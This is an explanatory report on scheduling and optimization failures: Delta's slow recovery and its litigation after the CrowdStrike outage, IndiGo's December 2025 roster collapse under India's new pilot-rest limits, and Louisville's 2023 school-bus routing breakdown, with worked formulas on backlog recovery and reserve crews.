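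### Catching up after a restart

A repaired crew-tracking computer has only the data entered before it failed. Staff then have to catch up on everything that has changed since, while new changes keep arriving, as happened at Southwest.

The time this takes depends on how much spare capacity the airline has. Suppose $a$ crew changes arrive every hour, the staff and software together can process $c$ an hour, and the outage lasts $d$ hours. When the system returns, $ad$ changes are waiting. The backlog shrinks by only $c-a$ an hour, so clearing it takes

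$$\frac{ad}{c-a} \text{ hours.}$$

Suppose two hypothetical airlines can each process 240 changes an hour, and each loses its computers for six hours. At the first, 160 changes arrive every hour. When the computers return, 960 changes are waiting, and the backlog shrinks by 80 an hour, so the airline catches up in 12 hours. At the second, 220 changes arrive every hour. Its backlog starts at 1,320 and shrinks by only 20 an hour, so catching up takes 66 hours. The second airline has 38% more changes than the first but takes five and a half times as long to recover.

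Delta's slow recovery is therefore weaker evidence of terrible technology than it looks. A moderately slower crew system or a moderately busier weekend could have made Delta's recovery take days longer than United's. The formula also helps distinguish the rival explanations. Having more Windows computers to repair would have lengthened Delta's outage, increasing $d$. An outdated crew-tracking tool would have lowered $c$, which slows recovery far more when $c$ is already close to $a$. Engineers from CrowdStrike or Microsoft could have helped Delta repair its computers sooner, but they couldn't have known where its pilots were.

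An airline can also stop flying for a while, as Comair did on Christmas Day. With no new changes arriving, the second invented airline would clear its backlog in five and a half hours instead of 66. Stopping means a day or so without flights, which is much easier to accept when the alternative is crewing 1,100 flights on paper. Delta kept flying and had 10,000 delays. It is unclear whether a short, complete stop would have served its passengers better, because a stop also leaves more crews and aircraft out of position.

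Payroll offices had an easier version of the problem. Once Kronos was working again, it could record new hours as employees worked them, so the backlog of timesheets was large but no longer growing.

### Who pays for Delta's five days

Delta puts its lost revenue and extra costs at $550 million, less $50 million saved on fuel, according to Gizmodo. *Delta shares bounce back after airline reveals $380 million hit from CrowdStrike* (McKenna, 2024) reported an earlier, lower figure for the effect on a single quarter. Delta sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court in October 2024, and CrowdStrike sued Delta in turn.

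Delta's main claim is that CrowdStrike released the update everywhere at once, with hardly any testing. In May 2025, Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe ruled that Delta could try to prove gross negligence, according to Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025). Ellerbe noted Delta's allegation that a test on one computer would have revealed the error. Delta may also pursue a computer trespass claim, arguing that CrowdStrike had promised not to install an unauthorized "back door". The ruling decided only whether the allegations could support a case, not whether they are true.

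Reports disagree about which other claims survived. Transportation Today says that Ellerbe dismissed the claims of fraud, product liability and deceptive business practices, while ch-aviation says that all claims except two withdrawn ones can proceed. CrowdStrike's *Commitments and Contingencies*, the company's summary for investors, says only that the judge granted its motion to dismiss in part and denied it in part, and that the two sides are still exchanging evidence.

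The two sides are far apart on how much money is at stake. Michael Carlinsky, a lawyer for CrowdStrike, expects that Delta will lose or that Georgia law will limit the damages to a few million dollars, according to 2LT International News. If the case reaches damages, the court may have to separate the losses caused by the crash from those caused by the slow recovery. CrowdStrike's update stopped the computers, but an airline's choices of crew software and staffing affect how fast it recovers. United's 1,500 cancellations give a rough idea of what the update alone might do to an airline of that size. That figure can't be used to determine how many of Delta's additional cancellations were its own fault, because Delta might have had fewer computers to repair and fewer changes to enter if CrowdStrike hadn't sent the update to so many machines at once.

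The dispute was still unresolved in mid-2026. CrowdStrike (2026) told investors that it couldn't estimate its possible losses from the outage. In the three months to the end of April, it spent $18 million, after insurance, on related legal and other costs. It had also offered small settlements to some customers.

A federal court in Texas dismissed passengers' class action against CrowdStrike in June 2025 because federal law blocks state-law claims about airline services, according to CrowdStrike (2025). Another judge allowed passengers to sue Delta over refunds. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution still listed passengers' suits against both companies as pending a year later.

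United recovered sooner but has also gone to court over the outage. It is suing Homesite, one of its insurers, for a $5 million share of its losses, according to Insurance Business' *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim* (2026). United says the other seven insurers paid.

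## IndiGo, December 2025: rosters with too little slack

IndiGo, India's largest airline, cancelled 2,507 flights and delayed 1,852 between December 3 and 5, 2025. The disruption stranded more than 300,000 passengers, according to News On AIR's *DGCA imposes over Rs 22 crore fine on IndiGo Airlines* (2026). The main change was that stricter limits on pilots' working hours had taken full effect on November 1, and by its own figures IndiGo had fewer captains than those limits required. The airline reported technical glitches, but they were minor compared with the outages at Comair and Delta, and it reported no storm as large as the one before Southwest's collapse.

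### Tighter limits on night flying

India's aviation regulator, the Directorate General of Civil Aviation (DGCA), published the new limits in January 2024 to reduce pilot fatigue. Airlines resisted, and the DGCA suspended the limits until pilots' associations went to court, as Mohan (2025), in *IndiGo crisis reveals why India's new air safety rules are vital*, reports. They then came into force in two phases, on July 1 and November 1, 2025. DW and Mohan describe the main changes:

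| Limit | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly rest | 36 hours | 48 hours in a row, including two nights |
| Night landings per pilot | 6 a week | 2 a week |
| Hours that count as night | Midnight to 5 a.m. | Midnight to 6 a.m. |

The longer rest leaves a pilot 120 of the week's 168 hours in which to work, down from 132, a cut of 9%. For an airline that flies a lot at night, the landing limit matters more than the longer rest. If a crew base has 60 night landings a week, ten captains could cover them under the old limit, but the new one requires 30. Landings between 5 and 6 a.m. now count too, so the 60 may become 70. Captains who land at night can also fly by day, so the airline doesn't have to hire 20 more. But it has to spread the night flights over many more rosters, and a captain who lands at 2 a.m. can't work later that morning.

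Stricter rules leave a solver with fewer legal pairings, so the cheapest plan for the same timetable costs at least as much as before.

An airline executive told Mohan that full compliance would take 20% more pilots, and Indian airlines have since put the figure at about 25%. IndiGo told the regulator that it needed 2,186 captains in October and 2,422 in November, an increase of only 11%, according to Connected to India (2025). In December it had 2,357, 65 fewer than it had said it needed in November. It had 41 more first officers than it needed, but they couldn't fill in for captains.

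The old limits had also provided slack that airlines didn't have to plan. A pilot with two night landings on the roster could legally make four more that week if evening flights ran past midnight. Under the new limit, the same roster was still legal but left no room for a late flight. An airline could therefore comply with the new limit and still be much easier to disrupt than before.

### December 2 to 5

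The share of IndiGo flights that ran on time fell from 84% in October to 68% in November, according to Moody's figures in *How India's largest airline lost control and threw air travel into chaos* (Mateen and Inamdar, 2025). On the evening of December 2, a check-in system glitch delayed late-night flights, people with direct knowledge of events told Deccan Herald.

Late-evening delays could reduce pilots' availability for later flights. A flight due at 11:40 p.m. that lands at 12:10 a.m. uses up one of the pilot's two night landings for the week and pushes back the start of the next duty. ANI's *IndiGo's Flight Fiasco* (2025) reports that IndiGo gave the regulator a similar but more general explanation, that poor punctuality had reduced the number of available crews.

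The shortage of captains alone can't account for what followed. IndiGo was missing 65 captains, or 2.7% of the number required, and 2.7% of its roughly 2,000 daily flights is about 55. But on December 5 the airline operated only 706 flights, civil aviation minister Naidu told parliament in *Statement Regarding Operational Disruption in the services of Indigo* (2025).

IndiGo's tight schedule helps explain the difference. Its aircraft typically spent 20 to 25 minutes on the ground between flights, compared with an industry average of 45. Shakti Lumba, the airline's first head of operations, told Deccan Herald that one cancellation would affect at least six flights. One aircraft left with three cabin crew members assigned to another flight, which then couldn't leave. A pilot waited for days in a Middle Eastern hotel for a flight home.

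IndiGo also chose to cancel many of its flights on December 5 to clear the airports and move crews and aircraft back into position, which it called "rebooting" the network. Moody's put that day's cancellations at about 1,600, a total that includes these deliberate cuts as well as the cancellations forced by the disruption. Southwest and Comair had made similar cuts after their own schedules broke down.

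### Why an optimizer cuts reserves

Airlines keep some pilots on reserve each day to replace colleagues who are ill, late or at their duty limit. A reserve crew costs money every day but is useful only when something goes wrong. If every crew turns up and every flight leaves on time in the solver's model, reserves add cost without any benefit, so the best number is zero. Planners can require a minimum number, but in the model any reserves above that minimum still only add cost. The same applies to long connections and spare hours before a duty limit.

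Suppose an airline needs 100 crews a day, and each has a 3% chance of dropping out, independently of the others. If $X$ is the number that drop out, the chance that $r$ reserve crews are too few is

$$P(X > r) = \sum_{k=r+1}^{100} \binom{100}{k}\, 0.03^k\, 0.97^{100-k}.$$

| Reserve crews | Chance of running short |
|---|---|
| 6 | 3% |
| 5 | 8% |
| 3 | 35% |
| 2 | 58% |

Three crews drop out on an average day, but three reserves are too few on about one day in three. With six reserves, the airline runs short about once a month, and with five, about once every 12 days. A manager who cuts the reserves from six to five saves a crew's pay every day and may see no harm for a week or two.

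If a new rest rule means the same flights need four more crews, those crews come from the six reserves. That leaves two, and the chance of running short rises from 3% to about 58%. Nobody decided to cut the reserves, and the need for crews rose by only 4% in this example. By comparison, IndiGo's estimate of the captains it needed rose by 11%.

The example can also show when a reserve is worth its pay. Let $c$ be the daily cost of a reserve crew and $L$ the loss when a crew's flights go uncovered. Adding one more reserve to the existing $r$ pays off if

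$$P(X > r)\,L > c.$$

The fourth reserve is needed on 35% of days, so it pays for itself if an uncovered crew costs the airline about three times a reserve's daily pay. The sixth is needed on only 8% of days, so it pays for itself if an uncovered crew costs about 12 times a reserve's daily pay. A former IndiGo pilot told Mohan that the airline's pilots fly four flights a day, so one uncovered crew can force the airline to cancel four flights and refund their passengers. If planners leave $L$ out of the model, no reserve can pay for itself.

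### Storms and robust scheduling

The example understates the risk from bad weather because it assumes crews drop out independently. A storm or a computer fault affects many of them at once. Suppose each crew has a 2% chance of dropping out on nine days in ten and a 12% chance on the tenth, when there is a storm. The average is still 3%, but six reserves are now too few on 10% of days instead of 3%. The shortages are also larger. When crews drop out independently, an airline that runs out of reserves is usually one crew short. On a typical stormy day it is six short, and if that shortage leaves aircraft and other crews in the wrong cities, more crews will be missing the next day.

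Robust scheduling accounts for such disruptions before the plan is final. One way is to add the expected cost of disruption to the solver's objective, as Baty and Parmentier did with delays at Air France. Another is to cap the chance of running short. With a 5% cap, the airline in the example needs six reserves if dropouts are independent and 12 if they cluster on stormy days. Planners who don't trust their probabilities can instead require a plan that works whichever crews drop out, up to a chosen number.

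Planners can also protect a schedule without adding staff. They can keep a crew with its aircraft, so that one late arrival delays one departure instead of two. They can schedule crews to be at the same airport at the same time, so that controllers can swap them, and add spare time after the flights that most often run late. A solver can do all of this if somebody includes it in the objective or constraints.

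A robust plan looks worse beforehand because its planned cost is higher. The saving appears only in the actual cost of the month's flying, which Barnhart and colleagues found could be well above the planned cost. Managers also have to choose the value of $L$ or the acceptable risk. Past data might not have helped IndiGo much in November 2025, because the airline had collected nearly all of it under the old limits, when a late evening flight disrupted the next day's roster less.

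### The regulator's inquiry

The DGCA appointed a four-member committee, which submitted its report on December 26. The report is confidential, according to Business Today's *DGCA panel submits confidential report on IndiGo's mass flight disruptions* (2025), but the regulator published a summary of the findings in January. *IndiGo flight disruptions* (Sharma, 2026) gives the fullest account of those findings.

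The committee blamed the disruption primarily on "over-optimisation of operations", poor preparation for the new limits, deficient software support and weak management. It found that IndiGo had designed its rosters to maximize duty periods and had left minimal margins for recovery. The airline was also relying more on deadheading, extended duties and tail swaps, which move a flight to a different aircraft. These can help cover flights when crews are scarce, but deadheading uses up duty time while a pilot travels as a passenger, and a crew that changes aircraft needs both its incoming flight and its next aircraft to arrive on time.

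"Over-optimisation" is a slightly misleading word, because a solver can't minimize the true cost of an operation too well. The problem arises when it minimizes something else, such as the cost of a month without delays. The civil aviation ministry more precisely described an "overriding focus on maximising utilisation" of crews, aircraft and the network.

The regulator fined IndiGo 222 million rupees, about $2.5 million. Of this, 18 million was for breaches of several aviation requirements, and 204 million was for 68 days of failing to comply with the new limits, at three million a day. IndiGo also had to provide a bank guarantee of 500 million rupees, which the regulator releases in stages as it verifies reforms to management, staffing, software and board oversight.

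InterGlobe Aviation's *Disclosure under Regulation 30 of SEBI* (2026), a stock exchange filing by IndiGo's parent company, lists the actions against individuals. The regulator cautioned the chief executive, Pieter Elbers, and warned the chief operating officer and the managers responsible for flight operations and crew planning. It also ordered IndiGo to remove the head of its control center from operational duties. Elbers has since left, and the airline has appointed Willie Walsh, the former head of the airline association IATA, according to The Week's *20 years of IndiGo* (2026).

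According to Outlook Business' *CCI Orders Probe into IndiGo After Widespread Flight Disruptions*, IndiGo expected to pay customers more than five billion rupees, which is over 20 times the fine. An airline that weighed only the fine against the pay of several hundred more pilots might well have accepted the fine rather than hire them.

### The roster software

The program that built the December rosters isn't publicly known. IndiGo's *Senior Manager* (2025), a job advertisement from April of that year, names Jeppesen as the airline's main crew management system. IndiGo's *Associate Director- Crew Systems* (2026), from February 2026, names a rival product, AIMS. IndiGo may have been switching between them, or it may have used one to plan rosters and the other to track crews.

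The regulator hasn't explained what the software's "deficiencies" were. No one has published the costs that IndiGo's planners gave the solver, the number of reserves they required, or how often they changed its rosters by hand. IndiGo hired a consultancy, Chief Aviation Advisors, to find the root cause, but has apparently not released the result.

Crew-scheduling programs of this kind normally check every duty against the legal limits. QOSHE's *IndiGo fiasco* (2025), a column first published in The Statesman, argues that IndiGo's managers must therefore have had weeks of warning that they lacked pilots. This is plausible, but the column infers it from how such programs usually work and assumes that IndiGo had entered the new limits in time.

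Reports conflict on whether IndiGo had adapted its rosters to the new limits. Mohan writes that it was the only airline that hadn't, and that Air India had configured its rostering software for them at least two weeks before the deadline. According to Deccan Herald's sources, IndiGo had recently adjusted its pilot roster to include the new rules. If planners had not entered the limits, the rosters would have looked complete until somebody noticed the duties were illegal. If they had entered them, the program could have produced a legal roster with a pilot for every flight but almost no spare pilots.

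A legal but fragile roster fits the timing better. IndiGo flew under the new limits for a month, with worsening punctuality, before a fairly ordinary glitch set off the collapse. Most legality checks would not have flagged such a roster, because the law limits each pilot's hours but doesn't set a minimum number of spare pilots. But the regulator found that IndiGo had failed to implement the new limits promptly and effectively, so some rosters may also have been out of date.

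### Weather, hiring or planning

IndiGo listed five contributing factors in its first reply to the regulator: minor technical glitches, the change to the winter schedule, bad weather, congestion and the new limits. In its request for relief from the limits, it had also admitted to "misjudgment and planning gaps", according to Storyboard18's *IndiGo seeks DGCA exemption following 'misjudgment' in crew planning* (2025). By 2026 it was describing the disruption as a "one-off event" with partly unforeseen causes, in a submission published in the Competition Commission of India's *Notice Inviting Public Comments on the Commitment Application* (2026). IndiGo also said there that the DGCA had reached the same conclusion, which is hard to reconcile with the regulator's published findings.

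All five factors were probably real, but other Indian airlines faced the same weather, congestion and rules without a comparable collapse. Some had an easier task. SpiceJet, for example, is far smaller and leased foreign aircraft whose crews followed their home countries' limits. Still, IndiGo had nearly two years' notice of the new limits and set its own winter schedule.

Pilots' associations say that IndiGo hired too few people. They and other experts told Mohan that the airline stopped recruiting pilots in February 2025, while its competitors were hiring. In the financial year that ended in March 2026, IndiGo added 18,000 flights but only 330 pilots, according to Business Today's *Inside IndiGo's FY26 hiring gap* (2026). In a rough comparison based on Mohan's figures, IndiGo had about 2.5 pilots for each daily flight and Air India Express, another low-cost airline, had 3.2, though Air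 India Express flies many longer routes to the Gulf.

A government review reached the opposite conclusion and blamed rostering instead of pilot numbers. Tripathi of the Hindustan Times obtained an internal document that listed 4,575 pilots at IndiGo in November for 307 aircraft. A common international norm is six crews of two pilots for each aircraft, which comes to 3,684 pilots, so the review found a surplus of 891. It also found that pilots were flying only 55% of the 100 hours a month that the rules allow, according to a summary in Accuracy Shipping's *DGCA committee files report on IndiGo chaos, contents confidential*.

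Neither figure proves that IndiGo had pilots to spare. An airline with very short stops fits more flights into each aircraft's day, so it needs more crews per aircraft than the norm suggests. The monthly total also wasn't the limit that mattered, because a pilot with 45 unused hours this month still can't land at 1 a.m. after two night landings this week.

Officials have also contradicted the review. They told The Sunday Guardian that IndiGo had fewer than six crews per aircraft during the crisis and 7.2 in February, and that its crew buffer was zero in December. But 4,575 pilots for 307 aircraft is about 7.5 two-pilot crews per aircraft, and the number of pilots hardly changed over the winter. The officials must have been counting something narrower, perhaps the crews that IndiGo could roster under the new limits. If so, the dispute over whether IndiGo had too few pilots or bad rosters is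 partly about definitions, because the airline had enough pilots for a less demanding schedule but not for the one it was selling.

Other critics blame the regulator. Naidu told parliament that IndiGo had assured the government it would comply fully and was ready for the winter schedule. This suggests that officials accepted the assurance without testing it, although checking the reserves in the November roster might have raised doubts. IndiGo says it had been discussing its difficulties with the DGCA and asking for exemptions, so the regulator had some warning. The DGCA was also understaffed, with nearly half of its posts vacant, according to PRS's *Standing Committee Report Summary* of an August 2025 parliamentary report.

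The DGCA dismissed four of its flight operations inspectors after the crisis, and the ministry ordered an inquiry into the regulator itself. The Wire reported that a parliamentary committee found both the regulator's and IndiGo's answers "evasive and unconvincing". Better supervision might have prevented the collapse, but it would have done so by making IndiGo fly less or hire more, so the airline's own plan remains the main cause.

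### Did managers defer to the software?

The published findings mostly describe a plan that managers wanted. If managers ask for the greatest possible use of crews and aircraft, a solver that works correctly will produce rosters with long duty periods and little slack. The regulator's warnings concern poor oversight, staffing and planning. None describes a controller accepting a bad recommendation from software, so there is no public evidence of automation bias.

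Managers may still have deferred earlier, by trusting any plan that scored well on the objective they had set. They had some reason for that trust, because the airline had made a profit within three years of its founding and captured about two thirds of the domestic market with the same tight operation. But Lumba pointed out that the airline had developed this way of working when it had 100 to 200 aircraft, less than half its current fleet. Good results under the old limits were also weak evidence of how the rosters would perform under the new ones.

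If a stronger kind of deference occurred, it was most likely in the crew estimate. IndiGo said it had underestimated how many pilots the new limits required. If the estimate came from a program that assumed punctual flights, and managers adopted it without simulating ordinary delays, they deferred to the software on the most important number in the winter plan. If they had already decided to stop hiring and told planners to fit the schedule to the pilots available, the software had little influence.

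The hiring freeze reportedly began nine months before the night limits took effect, which makes the second account somewhat more likely. The crew forecast IndiGo used when it committed to its winter schedule could show which account is right, especially if it includes planners' assumptions about delays and sickness.

### Recovery and relief from the rules

On December 5, the DGCA exempted IndiGo from two provisions on night duty until February 10, 2026. This let the airline count night as ending at 5 a.m. again, which freed pilots for early morning flights. The regulator also withdrew a clause that had stopped all airlines from counting leave as weekly rest, according to South First.

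These changes immediately restored slack to the rosters without adding pilots, but did so by reducing pilots' rest. The Airline Pilots' Association of India objected that the DGCA had agreed on November 24 not to exempt any airline for commercial reasons, according to Wolters Kluwer's *When Competition Failed Its Stress Test* (2026). ThePrint's *Rosters and Red-eyes* reports that the president of another group, the Federation of Indian Pilots, accused IndiGo of trying to "arm-twist the government". IndiGo's chairman denied that the airline had engineered the crisis. The regulator later fined IndiGo for not complying with the limits on each of the 68 days from December 5 to February 10, almost exactly the period of the exemption.

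On December 9 the DGCA also ordered IndiGo to cut its schedule by 5% (Sinico, 2025, *IndiGo ordered to cut flights by 5%*), and it later raised the cut to 10% of the winter schedule. It placed two inspectors in the airline's control center and required daily reports on where crews were and how many reserves IndiGo had used, according to Lokmat Times (2026). To help passengers, the government capped fares and ran extra trains.

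IndiGo was operating over 1,800 flights a day again within a few days. It can't have hired or trained many pilots in that time, so the recovery came from the mass cancellation, the exemption and the lighter schedule. These happened so close together that their effects are hard to separate. The airline had cancelled about 4,500 flights by December 9.

The exemption ended on schedule, and IndiGo told the regulator it had enough pilots to avoid further cancellations. It needed about 2,280 captains and had about 2,400, according to Gulf News' *IndiGo tells India's DGCA operations will be smooth after February 10*. In December it had been 65 captains short, so its position had improved by about 185. Roughly three quarters of that improvement came from needing fewer captains, probably because of the smaller schedule, and the rest from having more of them. If IndiGo returns to its old schedule without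 hiring, most of the improvement will disappear.

Airlines still have some relief from the night limits. In October 2026 the DGCA extended a set of relaxations for the third time, to March 31, 2027 (Sam, 2026, *DGCA Extends Pilot Rest Rule Deadline To March 2027*). Pilots may make three night landings instead of two at certain hours if they then rest for twice as long as they worked. Airlines cited fuel prices, longer routes and the cost of extra crews. The Federation of Indian Pilots wants the government to withdraw the extension, arguing that airlines will keep relying on the relaxations instead of hiring pilots and changing their schedules.

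## Louisville's school buses, August 2023: a new route plan fails on its first day

Jefferson County Public Schools in Louisville, Kentucky, opened the 2023–24 school year with new bus routes and start times produced with an optimizer. On the first day, August 9, some children waited for buses that never came, and the last child left a bus at 9:58 p.m., according to Louisville Public Media's *JCPS might not overhaul bus routes this fall* (2023). The district then closed its schools. Elementary and middle schools reopened on August 18 and high schools on August 21, according to WHAS11's *AlphaRoute, the consulting company JCPS used, says it did not use AI*. Students missed six or seven school days.

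The fullest account of the failure is *An Assessment of the Transportation Program and the Transportation Activities*, an audit that the district commissioned from Prismatic Services. Prismatic conducted 101 interviews and surveyed school principals. It also advises school districts on routes and start times, and AlphaRoute, which produced Louisville's plan, calls Prismatic a competitor.

### More routes to cover with fewer drivers

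A few years earlier, the district had enough drivers for 950 routes, each of which was one driver's work for the day. It ended the 2022–23 school year with 731 routes, and by August 2023 it had fewer than 600 drivers.

Meanwhile, the district was giving families in West Louisville the option of a school near home, which many had not had before. Most current students could stay where they were, so the buses had to serve two sets of school boundaries. Staff expected this to add 100 routes, and AlphaRoute estimated 125 from its modeling. With its old methods, the district would therefore have needed about 830 to 855 routes. AlphaRoute's plan used 567 buses, about a third below that estimate and 22% below the old number of routes.

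Most of the saving was to come from using each bus more often. The old timetable had two main start times, and the new one had three (7:40, 8:40 and 9:40) so that one bus could serve three schools in a morning. Six minor start times covered a few schools each. The school board approved the new timetable in March 2023. Officials also hoped to give teenagers more sleep, but ten high schools and twelve middle schools still started at 7:40.

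The district paid AlphaRoute $858,167 from 2021 on. It hired the company without competitive bids, relying on a justification that AlphaRoute had written, and the auditors found no sign that anyone had checked references. Two Ohio districts had trouble with the company's work before Louisville's launch, according to *The tech company touting its MIT connection that stranded Kentucky school kids* (Loller, O'Brien and Schreiner, 2023). Columbus couldn't adjust routes quickly enough, so it went back to its previous software in the middle of the school year. Cincinnati was dissatisfied with AlphaRoute's recommendations, so its staff rerouted buses and inspected every stop.

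### What the optimizer assumed

AlphaRoute began by sending the district a questionnaire about its goals and limits. The district's representative answered several questions with a guess and a question mark, and AlphaRoute then noted down different figures:

| Assumption | District's answer | AlphaRoute's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Time at each stop | "60?" seconds | 30 seconds |
| Extra time for each child | "10?" seconds | 5 seconds |
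| Arrival before the opening bell | "15-20?" minutes | 5 minutes |

According to WDRB, AlphaRoute expected an average run, meaning one trip to a school, to carry 46.7 students with 6.5 waiting at each stop, or about seven stops. Loading the bus would take 15 minutes by the district's timings and seven and a half by AlphaRoute's.

If the final plan used AlphaRoute's figures, the district's guesses were right, and the bus had no spare time between runs, it would fall seven and a half minutes behind on each run. Allowing for the five-minute margin, it would reach its three schools about 2, 10 and 17 minutes late, even without traffic or wrong turns.

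The district had asked for later starts for older students, less crowded buses and shorter rides. In its notes, AlphaRoute listed the goals as using fewer buses and moving start times, and treated crowding and ride length only as limits. A solver with those instructions will lengthen a child's ride up to the limit if that saves a bus.

The same thing happened with waiting times. The district allowed buses to arrive up to 40 minutes before the opening bell or after dismissal. Some staff said they had meant this only for exceptional cases, but AlphaRoute treated it as generally acceptable.

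Drivers also had more to learn. Louisville buses had traditionally made the same run in the morning and the afternoon. AlphaRoute dropped this rule, expecting to save 10% of the buses, and Prismatic estimates that at least 80% of runs then differed between morning and afternoon. Many drivers worked in unfamiliar areas. Their route sheets grew from about 12 pages to more than 30, yet lacked directions from the bus compound to the first stop.

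The plan also cut the share of runs that used depots, where children change buses, from at least half to below 20%. This spared some children a transfer, but buses drove 45% more miles in December 2023 than a year earlier. Driving farther gives a bus more chances to get stuck in traffic, but the extra mileage doesn't prove that the optimizer failed, because the district was short of drivers rather than fuel.

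The planners made the problem harder than necessary by reserving a seat for each of roughly 63,000 eligible students, although state figures suggest that only about 50,000 rode. Drivers knew how full their buses were, and the coordinators who ran the bus compounds could have asked them. That information might have freed some buses, or some time between runs.

### Who checked the plan

The audit describes no full test of the routes before the launch. While AlphaRoute was planning the routes, it sent the district proposed start times and charts of how many buses would be on the road, but not the length of each bus's working day or the number of children who would have longer rides. In July it delivered the routes as raw data, and staff said they had no time to check every one.

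The people best able to judge the routes had little part in planning them. AlphaRoute dealt mainly with the head of the district's mapping department and a retired chief of staff. The transportation director asked to join the planning months before the launch but was turned away. Staff told the auditors that the director was fairly new and had other problems to fix. Some also doubted that the department's specialists would be objective.

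The final routes arrived around July 17, just over three weeks before school started. In earlier years, the district had aimed to finish them by about July 1. The coordinators worked 35 days in a row to repair the plan, mostly by hand, using Google Maps or Waze to estimate how long an extra stop would take. The plan was much harder to change than the old routes because a child's morning and afternoon buses often belonged to different compounds, and nobody had given the coordinators a list showing which compound ran the child's other bus.

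The coordinators, principals and a representative of the drivers' union warned about the routes. In the auditors' survey, 77% of principals recalled having major concerns when they first saw the routes, and nearly all of those with concerns had told somebody. At one school, staff noticed that some buses weren't due until more than an hour after dismissal. They said the central office essentially replied, "let's see what happens on the first day of school."

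Several days before August 9, district leaders also had a report listing more than 70 schools where they expected buses to be 20 to 30 minutes late. That was nearly half of the roughly 150 schools and programs with bus service. Board members said nobody had told them of any problems.

Prismatic blames poor communication and a workplace culture that discouraged questions. Principals entered their concerns in a shared spreadsheet but didn't believe anyone was reviewing it for signs of a larger failure. It probably also mattered that the district couldn't fall back on the old routes, which needed at least 130 more drivers than it had and didn't fit the new start times or school assignments. The district could still have postponed the opening or brought students back in stages, as it did after the first day went wrong.

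Louisville's leaders deferred to the software when they adopted its plan, but they also had no other plan that their drivers could cover. Aaron Schecter, who studies automation bias at the University of Georgia, told Loller and colleagues that people had trusted AI as "a magic fix". Schecter hadn't examined the technology, and AlphaRoute says it used no AI in Louisville. Misplaced trust may explain why the district chose such an ambitious plan, but it explains less well why leaders went ahead with the launch, since by then they expected late buses at more than 70 schools.

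A small trial could have exposed such a bad plan weeks earlier. If a share $p$ of buses would run late, the chance that a trial of $n$ randomly chosen buses includes at least one late bus is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

With a third of buses running late, a trial of ten would include at least one late bus 98% of the time. Drivers would have to complete a whole morning's runs in order, with realistic pauses for boarding, because lateness builds up from run to run. The district had planned to start with a small number of schools in August 2022, but instead launched everything at once a year later. It would also have needed to decide before a trial which result would stop the launch. Otherwise, the leaders might have treated a bad trial as they treated the list of 70 schools.

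### The first day and the 5,000 added stops

GPS records from August 9 show how the delays grew through the morning:

| School start time | Buses arriving after the bell |
|---|---|
| 7:40 | 45% |
| 8:40 | 74% |
| 9:40 | 82% |

In the afternoon, more than half of the buses reached their schools after dismissal, and 16% were over 45 minutes late. The records are incomplete and include some false readings, but one would expect this pattern when the same bus serves one school after another.

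A late bus run delays the bus's later runs, much as a late flight delays an aircraft's later flights, but buses return to their compound every night. Louisville's buses were therefore in the right places the next morning, unlike Southwest's crews. Closing the schools gave staff time to work, but the district still had to change the plan to fix the problem.

AlphaRoute said the problem was that district staff had added about 5,000 stops after it delivered the routes, often without allowing time for them. Superintendent Marty Pollio gave much the same explanation but took responsibility. He said the new stops were for newly enrolled students and for parents who had asked for a different stop.

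Prismatic reports that the number of stops rose 15%, from 33,363 to 38,389, and argues that staff were repairing AlphaRoute's omissions. It estimates that about 3,000 of the new stops were for students who had stayed at their old schools and had no stop in the plan. Another 1,250 were for children with a stop in only one direction, and 200 were for two schools that the plan had mostly left out. John Hanlon, AlphaRoute's chief executive, told Louisville Public Media (2024) that the finding about the two schools was "100% untrue" and that fewer than 100 students had lacked a stop.

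Prismatic's estimates add up to 5,018 stops, which leaves only eight for everything else. But the district was also adding stops at parents' request, and WHAS11 reported on one such family shortly before school opened. Some of the auditors' estimates are therefore probably too high. Neither AlphaRoute nor the district could tell the auditors exactly why staff had added the stops.

Whoever was at fault, the added stops explain only part of the delay. Spread evenly over 567 buses, they come to about nine per bus each day, or four or five each morning. If each took two minutes, including the detour, a bus would finish its morning route about nine minutes late. Some buses surely got far more stops than the average. But staff normally add stops in July, so a workable plan needed room for them, and Pollio said, "We do not have room for error now."

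The two sides also disagree about why the routes came so late. Hanlon says that AlphaRoute delivered its intended final plan in May, and that the district then asked for another based on newer student data. Emails show that the district sent data for a "final scenario" on June 13, which supports part of this account. Prismatic replied that the May files were incomplete and that AlphaRoute shared them only so staff could check where the stops were, according to Louisville Public Media's *JCPS busing contractor disputes audit findings in report sent to school board* (2024).

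Using the May plan would have left more time for testing, but its student data would have been out of date by August because the district approved more than half of that year's school choice applications in between. An earlier application deadline would have helped with both problems. Most of the comparable districts that Prismatic surveyed finish their routes by July.

### Repairs by hand, then cuts in service

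AlphaRoute sent a team to Louisville on August 12. The district shortened some of the longest routes and changed how its depots worked. Two weeks after the first day, the last child got off the bus at 7:13 p.m. Pollio had hoped to redesign all the routes by October but now thought these smaller repairs might be enough. Drop-offs after 6:30 had been common the year before, so the district was closer to its old performance than it had seemed on the first day.

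The repairs didn't make the plan reliable. In a survey that ended in early January 2024, 76% of principals said busing was worse than the year before. Auditors visited 12 schools on January mornings, and at ten of them at least one bus arrived after the bell. Some families gave up the school they had chosen because no bus could take their child there, which undid part of the new school choice policy.

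In 2024 the district decided to stop busing students to its magnet schools, which offer special programs and draw from a wide area. Tatia Prieto, the lead auditor, had urged the board not to do this. Prieto thought better routing could avoid the cuts and said the district was short only 17 drivers. Rob Fulk, the district's operations chief, called that figure "patently false" and said staff had already trimmed the routes about as far as they could. Critics said the cut would be unfair to families who couldn't afford their own transportation.

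Prismatic had evidence that a leaner system was possible. Anne Arundel County in Maryland uses 519 buses for slightly more eligible students than Louisville has, partly by assigning extra students to buses that would otherwise run half empty. But Prismatic advises that county, and the county's schools differ from Louisville's. Prieto also argued that the district wouldn't have needed such drastic cuts if AlphaRoute's work had been sound. That argument is weak because a severe driver shortage could force cuts under any plan.

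District leaders accepted nearly all of the audit's recommendations but objected to how Prieto had presented them, according to Louisville Public Media's *Pollio, top JCPS staff send board a formal response to transportation audit* (2024). The district later considered eight candidates for new routing software and chose Traversa. A new central routing team will run the software, which the district planned to use fully from the 2026–27 school year, according to WDRB's *JCPS chooses million-dollar software to map out new bus routes*.

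### Boston, 2017: parents reject the start times

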